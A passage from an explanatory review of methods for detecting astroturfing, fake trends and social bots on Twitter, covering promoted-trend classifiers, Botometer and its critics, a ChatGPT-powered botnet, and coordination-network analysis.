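| Account creation dates and usernames | Anyone | Newcomers joining during a crisis |
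| Fast, one-sided retweeting | Anyone | Enthusiasm |
| Followers whom nobody follows | Anyone | Newcomers |
| Near-identical text | Anyone | Volunteers, fans and application templates |

Private data mainly helped Twitter by letting it find fake accounts before anyone used them. Researchers who collect tweets cannot see accounts that have never tweeted, so they could not have seen most of the 975,283 accounts in the Russian pool. Private data also helped show that the same operator controlled many accounts, because someone who varies the wording of each tweet may still register all the accounts in the same way.

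Even Twitter's records did not identify the people behind the Russian flood. They pointed to a seller of accounts but not to the buyer. Such records would be even less useful against a hired propagandist who used one account from home, because that person's registration and logins would look like any other user's and the payment would take place outside Twitter. In the Coakley case, the best clue to the organiser was a website's registration record, which did not come from Twitter.

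Private evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. Thomas and colleagues kept their four naming patterns secret to stop spammers from adapting, so other researchers could not test the patterns on new accounts. Verkamp and Gupta used evidence that others could examine, but account sellers could read their results too and avoid the 15-character clue by generating shorter names.

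## Telling promoted trends from organic ones

Twitter kept most of its evidence about manipulation private, but it put a public "Promoted" label on the places it sold in its list of trending topics. The Indiana group used these labels to study whether software could recognise promotion at the moment a topic became popular. DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly funded the work and also ran a bot-detection contest.

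Truthy's developers had labelled memes by hand and found only 61 truthy ones. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media*, avoided hand-labelling by using openly paid trends as a stand-in for campaigns that hide their promotion. They called this a first step. How well their results apply to astroturfing depends on how closely paid trends resemble hidden campaigns.

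### Paid trends as ground truth

An advertiser who bought a promoted trend got the top place on the list of trends for 24 hours. In 2013 this cost $200,000, as Barreiro reported in *Twitter ups promoted trend price tag to $200-K a day*. According to Twitter's *What are Promoted Trends?*, all users saw these trends, and clicking on one brought up the advertiser's tweet followed by other people's posts. Organic trends made the list by popularity, which Twitter measured using criteria it did not fully disclose.

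Varol and colleagues checked the US list every ten minutes between January and April 2013. They used 75 promoted hashtags from the whole four months and 852 organic ones from the first half of March. For each hashtag, they took the tweets from two days before it trended to two days after, using a 10 per cent sample of public tweets. On average, retweets made up 42 per cent of the tweets with a promoted hashtag and 33 per cent of those with an organic one. Replies made up 7.5 and 20 per cent respectively. But the two groups overlapped a good deal, and some promoted and organic hashtags had very similar curves of hourly volume.

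The researchers wanted realistic conditions, so they did not resample the data to balance the two classes. But promoted hashtags made up 8 per cent of the data only because they came from a period eight times as long as the organic ones did. At a rate of 75 in 120 days, about nine promoted hashtags would have appeared in the 15 days that produced the 852 organic trends, a share of about 1 per cent.

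### Features that change over time

Truthy had described each meme with a single set of numbers, while the new system recorded how the numbers changed over time. It calculated 487 features from the tweets in a six-hour window, moved the window forward by 20 minutes, and calculated them again. The classifier received 35 consecutive values of each feature, covering 17 hours and 20 minutes of tweets.

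| Class | What the features describe | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Parts of speech, length, links, hashtags and mentions | 168 |
| Sentiment | Mood of the wording and emoticons | 113 |
| Network | Retweets, mentions and hashtags that appear together | 101 |
| Users | Followers, past tweets and similar details of the accounts | 80 |
| Timing | Number of tweets and the gaps between them | 25 |

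There are so many features mainly because the system summarised most quantities with eight statistics, such as the minimum, the mean and the skew. Many features were redundant, so the researchers started with none and repeatedly added the one that improved the AUC most. They stopped when the gain fell below 0.05, usually with fewer than ten features.

### Dynamic time warping

To classify a new hashtag, the system looked for known hashtags with a similar history. Two histories can have the same shape but be slightly out of step. Suppose that one hashtag gets 0, 0, 4 and 1 tweets in four successive periods and another gets 0, 4, 1 and 1. Both have a single burst of four tweets, but it comes one period earlier in the second series. Comparing them period by period and adding up the squared differences gives

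(0 − 0)² + (0 − 4)² + (4 − 1)² + (1 − 1)² = 0 + 16 + 9 + 0 = 25

Dynamic time warping lets a value in one series match a value at a different time in the other, or several values in a row. It starts with a grid of the squared differences between every value in one series and every value in the other:

| | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | **0** | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| **0** | **0** | 16 | 1 | 1 |
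| **4** | 16 | **0** | 9 | 9 |
| **1** | 1 | 9 | **0** | **0** |

The method then looks for the path from the top left corner to the bottom right with the smallest total, moving only down, right or diagonally. The bold path matches both zeros of the first series with the single zero of the second, the 4 with the 4, and the final 1 of the first with both ones of the second. The values along this path add up to 0, so the distance after warping is 0.

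A computer can find the cheapest path without trying them all. If M(t, t′) is the squared difference in a cell, the lowest total cost of reaching that cell is

γ(t, t′) = M(t, t′) + min{γ(t − 1, t′ − 1), γ(t − 1, t′), γ(t, t′ − 1)}

The computer fills in the grid cell by cell, and the last cell gives the distance. Varol and colleagues first averaged the 35 values in groups of five, which left seven values per series and cut the grid from 1,225 cells to 49. They reported only a marginal loss of accuracy.

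Warping can also hide real differences. The series 0, 0, 0, 4 and 0, 4, 4, 4 have a distance of 0 too, although the first hashtag was busy for one period and the second for three.

### The nearest-neighbour vote

For each selected feature, the system found the five labelled trends closest to the new one and calculated what share of them were promoted. It then averaged these shares to get a score, with a higher score meaning that the hashtag was more likely to be promoted. If four of the five nearest trends were promoted on one feature, two on another and three on a third, the score would be (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.6.

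The researchers compared this method with two others. Plain nearest neighbours used the same vote but compared the series point by point. SAX-VSM turned each series into a short string of letters and compared the strings.

| Method | AUC before trending | AUC after trending | Effect of uncertain timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours with warping | Above 0.70 | About 0.95 | Small |
| Plain nearest neighbours | Above 0.70 | About 0.95 | Large drop |
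| SAX-VSM | Close to 0.5 | About 0.80 | Small |

Warping made the classifier more accurate when the researchers shifted each series by a random amount to simulate uncertainty about when the hashtag started trending. It made no noticeable difference when the exact starting time was known. The improvement would matter for a campaign that never reached the trends list and so had no official starting time.

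### Early or accurate

When a hashtag began trending, the AUC was about 0.75. The system had little data by then, because on average only 15 per cent of the tweets with a promoted hashtag and 13 per cent of those with an organic one had been posted.

Even 0.75 may be too high. The researchers don't mention a separate test set, so they appear to have chosen the features by their cross-validation scores and then reported results for the same trends. This favours features that did well by luck. With 75 promoted and 852 organic trends, the best of 487 independent features would score about 0.6 even if none were informative.

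The classifier did best 6 hours and 40 minutes after trending, when most of a campaign's intended audience may already have seen it. An earlier, shorter paper by the same group, *Detection of Promoted Social Media Campaigns* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2016), obscured this trade-off by giving an AUC of 95 per cent for "early detection" in its abstract. The 2017 paper reports that figure only for detection after trending.

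Which features were most useful also changed over time. The table gives counts for the ten most useful at the moment of trending and 13 hours and 20 minutes later.

| Class | At trending | 13 hours 20 minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 4 | 1 |
| Timing | 2 | 4 |
| Network | 2 | 2 |
| Content | 2 | 2 |
| Sentiment | 0 | 1 |

Varol and colleagues suggest that the first people to use a hashtag reveal a lot about its origin, until the crowd that follows outnumbers them. They say timing and network features become more useful as the crowd grows, but the top ten features include two network features at both the earlier and later points.

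### What the errors show

The researchers listed the mistakes the classifier made at the later of these two points. The false alarms included #watchsuitstonight and #madmen, which they said had been promoted on television and radio rather than through Twitter. They argued that these hashtags were correctly flagged and that labelling them "organic" had unfairly lowered the classifier's score. If so, this would be the study's best evidence that a classifier trained on paid trends can recognise other kinds of promotion.

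But the researchers probably swapped the two lists of mistakes, which would make the supposed false alarms paid trends that the classifier missed. Several details point to this:

- The supposedly organic hashtags in the journal version of the study include #stingray and #timeto365. Chevrolet unveiled the Corvette Stingray on 13 January, according to Consumer Reports' *2013 Detroit* (2013), and Microsoft's *Tech Tuesday Live Twitter Chat with Office #Winchat* (2013) links #timeto365 to an announcement on 29 January. The organic sample was supposed to contain only trends from March.
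- Chevrolet bought a promoted trend for the launch, according to VentureBeat's *How Chevy's Corvette Stingray social media campaign scored 87M impressions*.
- The supposedly promoted hashtags include #20singersthatilike and #mentionsomeonecuteandbeautiful. It is hard to imagine an advertiser paying $200,000 for either.
- Varol and colleagues' public dataset uses 1 for organic trends and 0 for promoted ones. Software that treats 1 as the "positive" class would call a missed advertisement a false positive.

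If the lists were swapped, #watchsuitstonight was a paid trend that the classifier labelled organic. The example would then show a limit of the method rather than show that it can recognise promotion outside Twitter.

The lists contain 13 supposed false alarms and 16 supposed misses. If the lists are complete, the classifier caught 59 of the 75 promoted trends and raised 13 false alarms, or caught 62 and raised 16 if the two lists were swapped. Its precision was about 80 per cent either way. But the first half of March had only about nine promoted trends, so the classifier would have caught seven or eight of them and raised the same 13 or 16 false alarms. Only about one flag in three would have been right, and the flags would have come more than 13 hours after the hashtags started trending.

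Like Truthy's developers, Varol and colleagues considered false alarms less costly than misses, because a person could filter them out afterwards.

### Can advertising stand in for astroturf?

Promoted trends and astroturfing both give a topic more attention than it would otherwise get. But a promoted trend is openly labelled, so it lacks the concealment that defines astroturfing. The advertiser also doesn't need fake supporters, because Twitter shows the hashtag to everyone.

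Advertisements and covert campaigns also differ in the order of events. An advertiser's payment puts the hashtag on the trending list, and most of the promotion starts then. From data before that point, the classifier may mostly have learned what kinds of hashtags companies choose to promote. Varol and colleagues acknowledged that a promoted hashtag could have grassroots origins and look organic until the promotion began. Someone who wants to push a topic onto the list covertly has to create the activity beforehand. An early detector might therefore find more evidence of a covert campaign than of an advertisement, but a classifier trained on advertisements would not have learned to recognize that evidence.

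The high scores after trending may depend on the advertising slot. Thirteen hours after trending, a promoted hashtag would normally still have been at the top of the list, while many organic ones had probably dropped off. The most useful feature at that point was the number of tweets. Twitter's *Study: The value of Promoted Trends*, a marketing analysis of 35 promoted trends, found that brand mentions rose by 73 per cent on the day of the promotion. A covert campaign has no guaranteed place on the list to keep attracting people.

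Varol and colleagues' classifier improved with time, whereas Ratkiewicz and colleagues had found that successful astroturf came to look organic. This may be because ordinary users who join an astroturf campaign hide the accounts that started it, but those who join a promoted trend don't remove its advertisement from the top of the page. The classifier's accuracy still dipped at the longest delay, which Varol and colleagues thought might be because so many ordinary users had joined in.

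In *Social media trending*, a guest post about the study, Ferrara presented the method as a way to tell whether information was spreading "organically or artificially", which is broader than what the group had tested. The paper says only that the method could in principle detect astroturf, if researchers had data that followed such campaigns over time.

### Fake trends in Turkey

No one appears to have published a test of the 2017 classifier on covert campaigns. The nearest evidence on whether it would transfer comes from Vargas and colleagues, who tested a different classifier. It did much worse on unfamiliar state campaigns than on those it had trained on, and they found that tactics could differ strongly between campaigns. All of their campaigns were covert, so moving from advertisements to astroturf would be a bigger change.

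Later work on covert trends began by studying how the operators behaved. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) studied fake trends in Turkey. They signed up an account of their own for a free-follower scheme they suspected of hijacking accounts. Over six months, the operators used it to post 563 tweets, each containing a phrase that was about to trend, and quickly deleted them. Many accounts would post the phrase at almost the same time, along with random words such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", and usually delete the tweets within ten minutes.

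Twitter's ranking did not take deletions into account. In 71 per cent of cases, before the phrase appeared on the list, the operators had deleted all the tweets that Elmas and colleagues could see, so users who clicked on it found no trace of how it got there. These phrases typically started trending about five minutes after the tweets, compared with 63 minutes for other trends.

The researchers flagged a trend if a 1 per cent sample of tweets contained at least four deleted tweets of random words and the operators had deleted more than 45 per cent of all the random-word tweets. On later trends not used to set the rule, it caught 98.9 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms. It found 32,895 attacked trends between June 2015 and September 2019. The rule worked so well because posting random words and then deleting them is very unusual, but operators could avoid detection by writing ordinary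 sentences or leaving their tweets up.

The Indiana classifier might have detected the short gaps between these tweets, but none of its 487 features recorded deletions. Fake trends that entered Turkey's top ten also stayed there for a median of only 105 minutes, so most would have dropped off the list before the classifier reached its best accuracy at 6 hours and 40 minutes.

*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) also identified fake trends from their operators' distinctive posting patterns. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), which covers influence campaigns from six countries, looked for similarities between accounts instead of judging whether trends were fake.

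Covert advertising might still be a useful stand-in for political campaigns when training a detector. Elmas and colleagues sorted 6,566 fake trends from 2019 by topic and found 2,131 illicit advertisements, most of them for betting websites, and 802 political trends. The same groups of accounts often promoted both. One group pushed 80 slogans for the main opposition party and 80 for the ruling party, which suggests that its operators sold their services to anyone who paid. A detector trained on these groups' betting advertisements would at least have learned from accounts and methods that political clients also used.

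## From suspicious messages to suspicious accounts

Truthy and the trend classifier both examined one topic at a time and did not use what the accounts involved had posted on other topics. In May 2014 the Indiana group opened another public service, BotOrNot, which analyzed a single Twitter account's recent activity on any subject. Judging accounts also had a practical advantage, because an operator can easily abandon a hashtag but needs time to replace an account that has gathered followers.

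However, BotOrNot answered a different question. It estimated whether software was running an account, whereas astroturfing depends on whether the people behind an account are posing as independent citizens. The two don't always coincide:

| | Software runs the account | A person runs the account |
|---|---|---|
| Poses as an independent citizen | The bots that attacked Chris Coons | A paid commentator with an invented name |
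| Does not pose as one | An earthquake alert service | An ordinary voter |

A system for finding astroturf has to separate accounts that take part in astroturfing from those that don't. A bot detector separates automated accounts from human ones, so even a perfect one would miss a paid human commentator and flag an automated earthquake alert. In *Social Bots*, a survey by the tool's developers, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that accounts acting together are not always automated. They add that bots are a practical and cheap way to run a campaign, which is the best argument for looking for them. Many accounts are also only partly automated, because a person can write the posts and leave the rest to software.

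### How BotOrNot scored an account

In *BotOrNot* (2016), Davis, Varol and colleagues explain how the service worked. A visitor typed in an account name, and the software fetched the account's recent tweets and other people's tweets that mentioned it. From these it calculated more than 1,000 features in six classes:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| User | Language, location and creation date of the account |
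| Friends | Typical numbers of followers and posts among the account's contacts |
| Network | Patterns of retweets, mentions and hashtags used together |
| Timing | Rate of tweeting and the gaps between tweets |
| Content | Parts of speech |
| Sentiment | Happiness of the wording and emoticons |

A random forest then scored each account from its features. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the account is new and whether it posts at regular intervals. Each tree learns from a different random selection of accounts and features, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The account's score is the share of trees that classify it as a bot. BotOrNot used seven forests, one for each class of features and one for all the features together.

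If 70 of 100 trees vote "bot", the score is 0.7. This means only that the account looks more like the bots in the training data than an account with a score of 0.3 does, not that it has a 70 per cent chance of being a bot. According to Yang and Varol's survey, visitors very often misread the score as a probability, and the developers later switched to a scale from 0 to 5 to discourage this.

The training data came from a project by James Caverlee's team, which had identified bots with honeypots, decoy accounts that attract spammers. Davis and colleagues collected the tweets of about 15,000 of these bots and 16,000 legitimate accounts. The classifier's AUC was 0.95 in ten-fold cross-validation on these accounts. They warned that this figure probably overestimated its current performance because the training data were old.

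The labels had another weakness. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that Caverlee's team had labelled the accounts "content polluters" and had not claimed they were automated. The AUC therefore measures how well BotOrNot recognised spammers from 2009 and 2010, who may have had little in common with political astroturfers.

### The DARPA challenge

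In early 2015 DARPA held a four-week contest with reliable information about who ran the accounts, which most of this research lacked. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) explains that the data came from an earlier competition in which teams had run bots on Twitter to counter anti-vaccine activists. The organisers replayed this activity through an imitation of Twitter. Six contestants received 7,038 accounts with about 4.1 million tweets and had to find the bots that promoted vaccination.

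There were 39 such bots, or one account in 180, though the contestants did not know the number. At that ratio, a classifier with Truthy's false positive rate of 3.6 per cent would have wrongly flagged about 250 accounts. Teams gained one point for each correct guess and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong one. A team that found every bot also received a point for each day left in the contest.

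| Team | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses | Days left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
| University of Southern California | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| Indiana and Michigan | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |
| IBM | 39 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 5 | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | 0 | 24 |

Under these rules, a guess was worth making if it had more than a one-in-five chance of being right. A platform that suspended accounts by the same rules would accept almost four wrongful suspensions for every correct one.

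The results are impressive, but the contestants had information that a researcher studying a real campaign would lack. They knew that there were bots to find, what topic the bots discussed and which side they took. They also learned immediately from the contest's server whether each guess was right, so every guess gave them a reliable label. The Indiana team ran several classifiers at once, guessed the account with the highest combined score, and used the feedback to give more weight to the classifiers that had been right.

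The three leading teams found that machine learning alone was not enough, because they had too few examples to learn from. Sentimetrix, the winning company, found its first four bots by inspecting suspicious accounts by hand. It found 25 more by looking for accounts that were similar or connected to those four. It then trained a support vector machine, which identified the last ten.

This worked because people who build many bots usually run one program with different settings, which makes the bots resemble one another. When the Indiana team measured how similar the bots were, it found two types, one for each of the two teams that had designed them. BotOrNot scored each account separately, so it could not use a newly discovered bot to find others running the same program.

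### Later versions of Botometer

The Indiana group renamed the service Botometer and repeatedly retrained it. The third version added a "complete automation probability", or CAP, for users who wanted a real probability. In *Botometer 101* (2022), Yang, Ferrara and Menczer give the example of an account with a raw score of 0.96 and a CAP of 90 per cent, which means that 90 per cent of accounts with at least that score are bots. They call the other 10 per cent a false positive rate, but it is the share of flagged accounts that are human, so it corresponds to a precision of 90 per cent. The calculation depends on an assumed base rate of bots, which Gallwitz and Kreil give as 15 per cent.

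The fourth version, released in 2020, was meant to detect unfamiliar kinds of bots. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, trained random forests on one dataset and tested them on another. Human accounts still mostly received low scores, but so did many bots. Different kinds of bots have different distinguishing features. Fake followers, for example, follow far more accounts than follow them, while spammers use a lot of adjectives.

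The researchers therefore trained a separate forest for each kind of bot and kept the general forest to recognise humans. An account's score comes from the most confident forest. Suppose the general forest gives an account a bot score of 0.3, so its confidence that the account is human is 0.7. If the fake-follower forest gives a score of 0.9, the account's score is 0.9 before a final adjustment. If no specialised forest scores above 0.6, the account keeps the general forest's score of 0.3.

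In cross-validation, the new version had an AUC of 0.99. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues also tested it on six other datasets, two of which overlapped with the training data. Average recall rose from 42 to 84 per cent and precision from 52 to 64 per cent. On a combined test set, recall was 86 per cent and precision 70 per cent. Just over half the accounts in that set were bots, so these figures imply that the software flagged about 39 per cent of the humans as bots. If 15 per cent of accounts were bots, the same error rates would give a precision of about 28 per cent.

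One of the new training sets, called "astroturf", contained 505 hyperactive political accounts that systematically deleted posts or took part in "follow trains", in which users follow one another to gain followers quickly. Gallwitz and Kreil object that human activists use follow trains too. Adding these accounts may have helped Botometer find aggressive political campaigning, but the behaviour doesn't prove that software ran the accounts.

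After Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, the Indiana group turned Botometer into an archive called Botometer X, which no longer fetches and scores accounts on demand. Its scores come from data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API* (2024), notes from the group's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe). As of late 2026, Indiana University's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api* still describes an archive, though users who have their own data on an account can submit it for a new score.

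### Bots missed and people flagged

Grimme, Preuss and colleagues at the University of Münster found that BotOrNot could miss bots built to look human (*Social Bots*, 2017). They ran 27 purpose-built bots through the service, which gave them scores from 37 to 60 per cent, averaging 48. They concluded that it could not identify any of the bots individually. A threshold of 50 per cent, the most common choice, would have flagged 11 of the 27. The 76 per cent threshold later used in a study of German politics would have flagged none.

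As a group, however, the 27 bots scored significantly higher than ordinary accounts. Consistent with this, the developers later warned in *Botometer 101* that the tool can mislabel individual accounts and recommended comparing the scores of large groups. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, advise against group comparisons too, because they found that groups with the same share of bots could have quite different scores.

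Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used the third version of Botometer to score 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. They deliberately chose easy cases. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the newly collected bots openly described themselves as bots. They also used a labelled dataset from Botometer's developers.

Botometer's AUC was 0.93 for telling US politicians from bots but only 0.77 for German politicians. When the full collection was resampled so that 15 per cent of the accounts were bots, 41 per cent of the accounts flagged at the 76 per cent threshold were human, and Botometer missed about 80 per cent of the bots. When the humans were all German politicians, 76 per cent of the flagged accounts were human. The results also depended on the day, and 27 per cent of the newly collected bots had scores both above and below the threshold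 over the three months.

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues replied that the critics had assumed every politician's account was human. They also tested the fourth version on two of the critics' datasets, where it achieved F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.80 even after they removed bots that also appeared in those datasets from the training data.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had the stronger argument about the politicians. They checked all 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged as bots and found only one whose account showed any automation. She had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter as well, which is not astroturfing. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. The critics accepted that Botometer's fourth version performed better overall, but said it still lacked adequate training data in other languages and that its scores could still change over time.

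### Do thresholds produce the bots they count?

Gallwitz and Kreil argued that studies that used Botometer to detect bots had mostly examined accounts run by people. A typical study collected accounts that discussed a topic, scored them, and reported the share above some threshold as the share of bots. But the right threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what the study is meant to measure, so a researcher who expects many bots will choose a low threshold and find many.

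*Spotting political social bots in Twitter* (2020), a study of Spain's 2019 general election, set its threshold for bots at the 95th percentile of the scores, and so classified about 40,000 of some 778,000 accounts as bots. This method would label about 5 per cent of any group of accounts as bots, even if the group contained none.

Other researchers had better reasons for their thresholds. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 because the third version of Botometer had recalibrated its scores. Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) used 0.43, which gave the most accurate results on 206 accounts that people had labelled. Pew's approach avoids the circularity to the extent that the labels are correct, but the labellers could not see who was running the accounts either.

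*Botometer 101*, a tutorial by the Botometer team, shows that the choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. It compares tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple stock. At a threshold of 0.5, a larger proportion of the cryptocurrency tweets came from likely bots, but at 0.7 the proportion was larger for Apple. The tutorial therefore recommends checking a threshold against hand-labelled accounts from the data under study or, failing that, trying several thresholds.

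Two tools can also class similar numbers of accounts as bots without picking the same accounts. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) reports that Botometer classed 25.3 per cent of the accounts in a sample as bots and Bot Sentinel classed 26.5 per cent. The study took this as evidence that Botometer had measured the share accurately. But the tools classed only 61.9 per cent of the accounts the same way, and the expected figure would be 61.6 per cent if each had picked its share at random. Some disagreement is natural because Bot Sentinel also flags trolls, but that difference also makes the similar totals weak evidence of Botometer's accuracy.

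### What inspection of the flagged accounts found

Gallwitz and Kreil also tested Botometer on people whose identity was certain. In April 2018 it gave 47 per cent of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5. A year later this had fallen to 0.4 per cent, possibly because the developers had added these accounts to the training data. If so, that would help explain why Rauchfleisch and Kaiser got much better results for US politicians than for German ones. In May 2019 Botometer still flagged 12 per cent of Nobel laureates and 36 per cent of the staff of the German news agency dpa, and missed 61 per cent of the bots in a public directory.

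Such lists don't show how Botometer performs in a study, so Gallwitz and Kreil examined accounts flagged by the methods of two studies. Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger had reported that social bots made up 9.9 per cent of German parties' followers during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in 2019 with the same threshold, the share was 51.8 per cent, although the parties had fewer followers. They sorted the 270,572 flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th, and inspected those 109 accounts by hand.

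They found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had posted only one tweet, and many others had been inactive for months or years. One woman had used her only tweet to ask Microsoft for help with her account.

The other study, by Adam Dunn and colleagues, was about vaccine-critical tweets and concluded that bots played a limited role. The researchers counted 197,971 accounts as bots. Of the 121 that Gallwitz and Kreil could inspect, 116 showed no sign of automation. Many of these belonged to doctors and researchers who used their real names, and at least two were in the data because an appeal they had retweeted for a sick golden retriever mentioned vaccinations. The other five were partly automated but harmless, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs.

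Two later studies of the pandemic had similar results, according to Gallwitz and Kreil. One team labelled 500 accounts by hand and found no bots, while Botometer flagged 29. Another checked 68 flagged accounts and found that one was automated.

This is strong evidence that most of the flags in these studies were wrong, but it doesn't prove that there were no malicious bots. If the 121 accounts were a random sample, finding none would still be compatible with up to 2.4 per cent of the flagged accounts, or about 4,800, being malicious bots. Another 11 accounts in the sample no longer existed, and some may have been bots that Twitter had removed. Gallwitz and Kreil also didn't inspect the accounts that Botometer had rated as human, which is where well-disguised bots would be.

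They nevertheless wrote that they had yet to see "a single credible example of a malicious social bot". That is hard to reconcile with the 2011 attack that flooded Russian protest hashtags, which Twitter's own records linked to more than 25,000 accounts.

*Botometer 101* answers critics of this kind without naming them. It says that some cherry-pick small sets of accounts with many false positives to argue that no detection tool works or that social bots don't exist. The charge could apply to a list of Nobel laureates, but not to a sample of every 2,500th flagged account. The tutorial's call for critics to publish their labelled accounts is more constructive, and Gallwitz and Kreil published theirs. They complained that bot researchers were reluctant to do the same, and only Dunn's team gave them its list.

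The two sides also treated inactive accounts differently. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues inspected 50 accounts labeled "human" that the fourth version scored as likely bots. They judged most of the labels out of date, partly because some accounts had been inactive for years. Gallwitz and Kreil counted inactive accounts as false alarms. An abandoned account is neither automated nor part of a campaign, so the critics' approach makes more sense if the aim is to find astroturf.

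### A botnet that used a language model

A year after Gallwitz and Kreil's paper, Botometer developers Yang and Menczer (2023) described a network of more than a thousand fake accounts that Botometer could not detect. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* named the network "fox8" after a website it promoted. The accounts posted stolen selfies and apparently used ChatGPT to write tweets and replies. The operation was commercial, mainly promoting cryptocurrency and suspicious news sites, but a political campaign could use the same method.

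Yang and Menczer found the network because its operator had carelessly let some accounts tweet the standard message ChatGPT uses to refuse some requests. They searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. In a sample of 100, about three quarters seemed to be people quoting ChatGPT. Some of the others linked to the same three websites, and a search for accounts that did so produced the 1,140 in the study.

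Botometer gave nearly all the accounts low scores, and its recall was close to zero with the threshold at the midpoint of its scale. This version had been trained before ChatGPT's release. Yang and Menczer add that even human experts could not easily have recognised the accounts individually.

Yang and Menczer then tried tools meant to recognise machine-written text. GPTZero gave probabilities near zero even for tweets that contained ChatGPT's refusals. OpenAI's detector did better. When they averaged its scores over each account's tweets, it separated the fox8 accounts from an equal number of human accounts with an F1 of 0.84.

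However, the same method flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, or 41 per cent. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen". Botometer's developers had thus run into much the same problem as its critics, and had found it the same way, by inspecting the flagged accounts.

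The accounts' connections were more revealing than their text. On average, each fox8 account followed about 13 others in the network. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had posted the phrase. Yang and Menczer concluded that methods for detecting coordinated groups could find this network, but might not work on other bots that use language models.

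Account age would not have helped, because most of the accounts were more than seven years old. The three websites dated only from February 2023, so the operator may have bought or taken over old accounts. If so, the accounts' behaviour would have changed abruptly. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) proposes using such changes for detection.

### Claims about bots in autumn 2026

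In 2017 Varol and others at Indiana estimated that 9 to 15 per cent of active Twitter accounts were bots. Gallwitz and Kreil note that this estimate came from an earlier version of Botometer and that nobody had checked the flagged accounts by hand. The 15 per cent figure then became the base rate behind Botometer's complete automation probability (CAP), and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used it in their test. The headline of a Down To Earth article that lists Menczer's university affiliation calls the question of how many bots Twitter has "difficult to answer" and beside the point.

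People still ask it, especially during elections. On 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterms, the Atlanta television station WSB-TV reported on the race for governor of Georgia in *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). The report cites Cyabra, a company that looks for signs of online manipulation. By Cyabra's count, accounts it judged inauthentic wrote "as many as 1 in 4 replies" on X at certain times, such as the week of a debate.

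"As many as" makes this figure a peak rather than an average, and it is a share of replies rather than accounts. If 750 people each replied once and ten fake accounts replied 25 times each, the fakes would produce a quarter of the replies but be only 1.3 per cent of the accounts. The station asked in its headline how often "a bot" was writing the comments, although a person may just as well run an inauthentic account. The report gives no error rate for Cyabra's method.

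Cyabra also said that hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another in the same conversations. Sincere partisans watching a debate may do that too. The company did not determine who ran the accounts, where they were or why they attacked both candidates. Without that information, the figure doesn't measure how much of the activity was astroturfing. Rajiv Garg of Emory University told the station that artificial intelligence had made such accounts much cheaper to run, which makes the claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

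Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex between 7 and 11 October. Posts on X then claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Donald Trump, Germany's AfD and Britain's Reform UK. Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by Graphika, a company that maps online communities, traces the most popular chart offered as evidence to a measure of automated web traffic from Yandex's network. The chart did not count social media accounts, and most of the traffic it measured comes from the program that indexes pages for Yandex's search engine.

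Graphika then checked the communities themselves and found that 1,022 accounts in its AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts on 11 October, 4 per cent fewer than the 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. The Sunday total had moved by as much as 38 per cent in the previous 11 weeks. Graphika found no notable drop in the other communities either, and the clearest declines were in Russian-speaking ones. These figures refute the claim that the strikes silenced a large share of these accounts. They do not show how many were Russian-run, because such accounts could have kept posting from computers that did not depend on Yandex.

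## Detecting groups of accounts that act together

The fox8 accounts looked human individually but not as a group. Many centrally run campaigns have this weakness. An operator can give each account a plausible name, photograph and history, but the accounts still have to promote the same cause, usually on the same instructions and often by the same deadline. Researchers therefore returned to analysing groups of accounts, as Lee and colleagues had done in 2011 by clustering near-identical tweets. The newer systems can compare almost anything that accounts do, and they flag accounts that act more alike than independent people should.

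### Building a coordination network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method. The group, which again included Menczer, broke it into steps:

1. Choose a trace that independent users would rarely share, such as the same link, image, wording or retweet within a short time.
2. Drop accounts with too little activity to judge, and list the traces that each remaining account left.
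3. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is, and connect the pair with an edge of that weight.
4. Keep only the strongest edges and read off the clusters.

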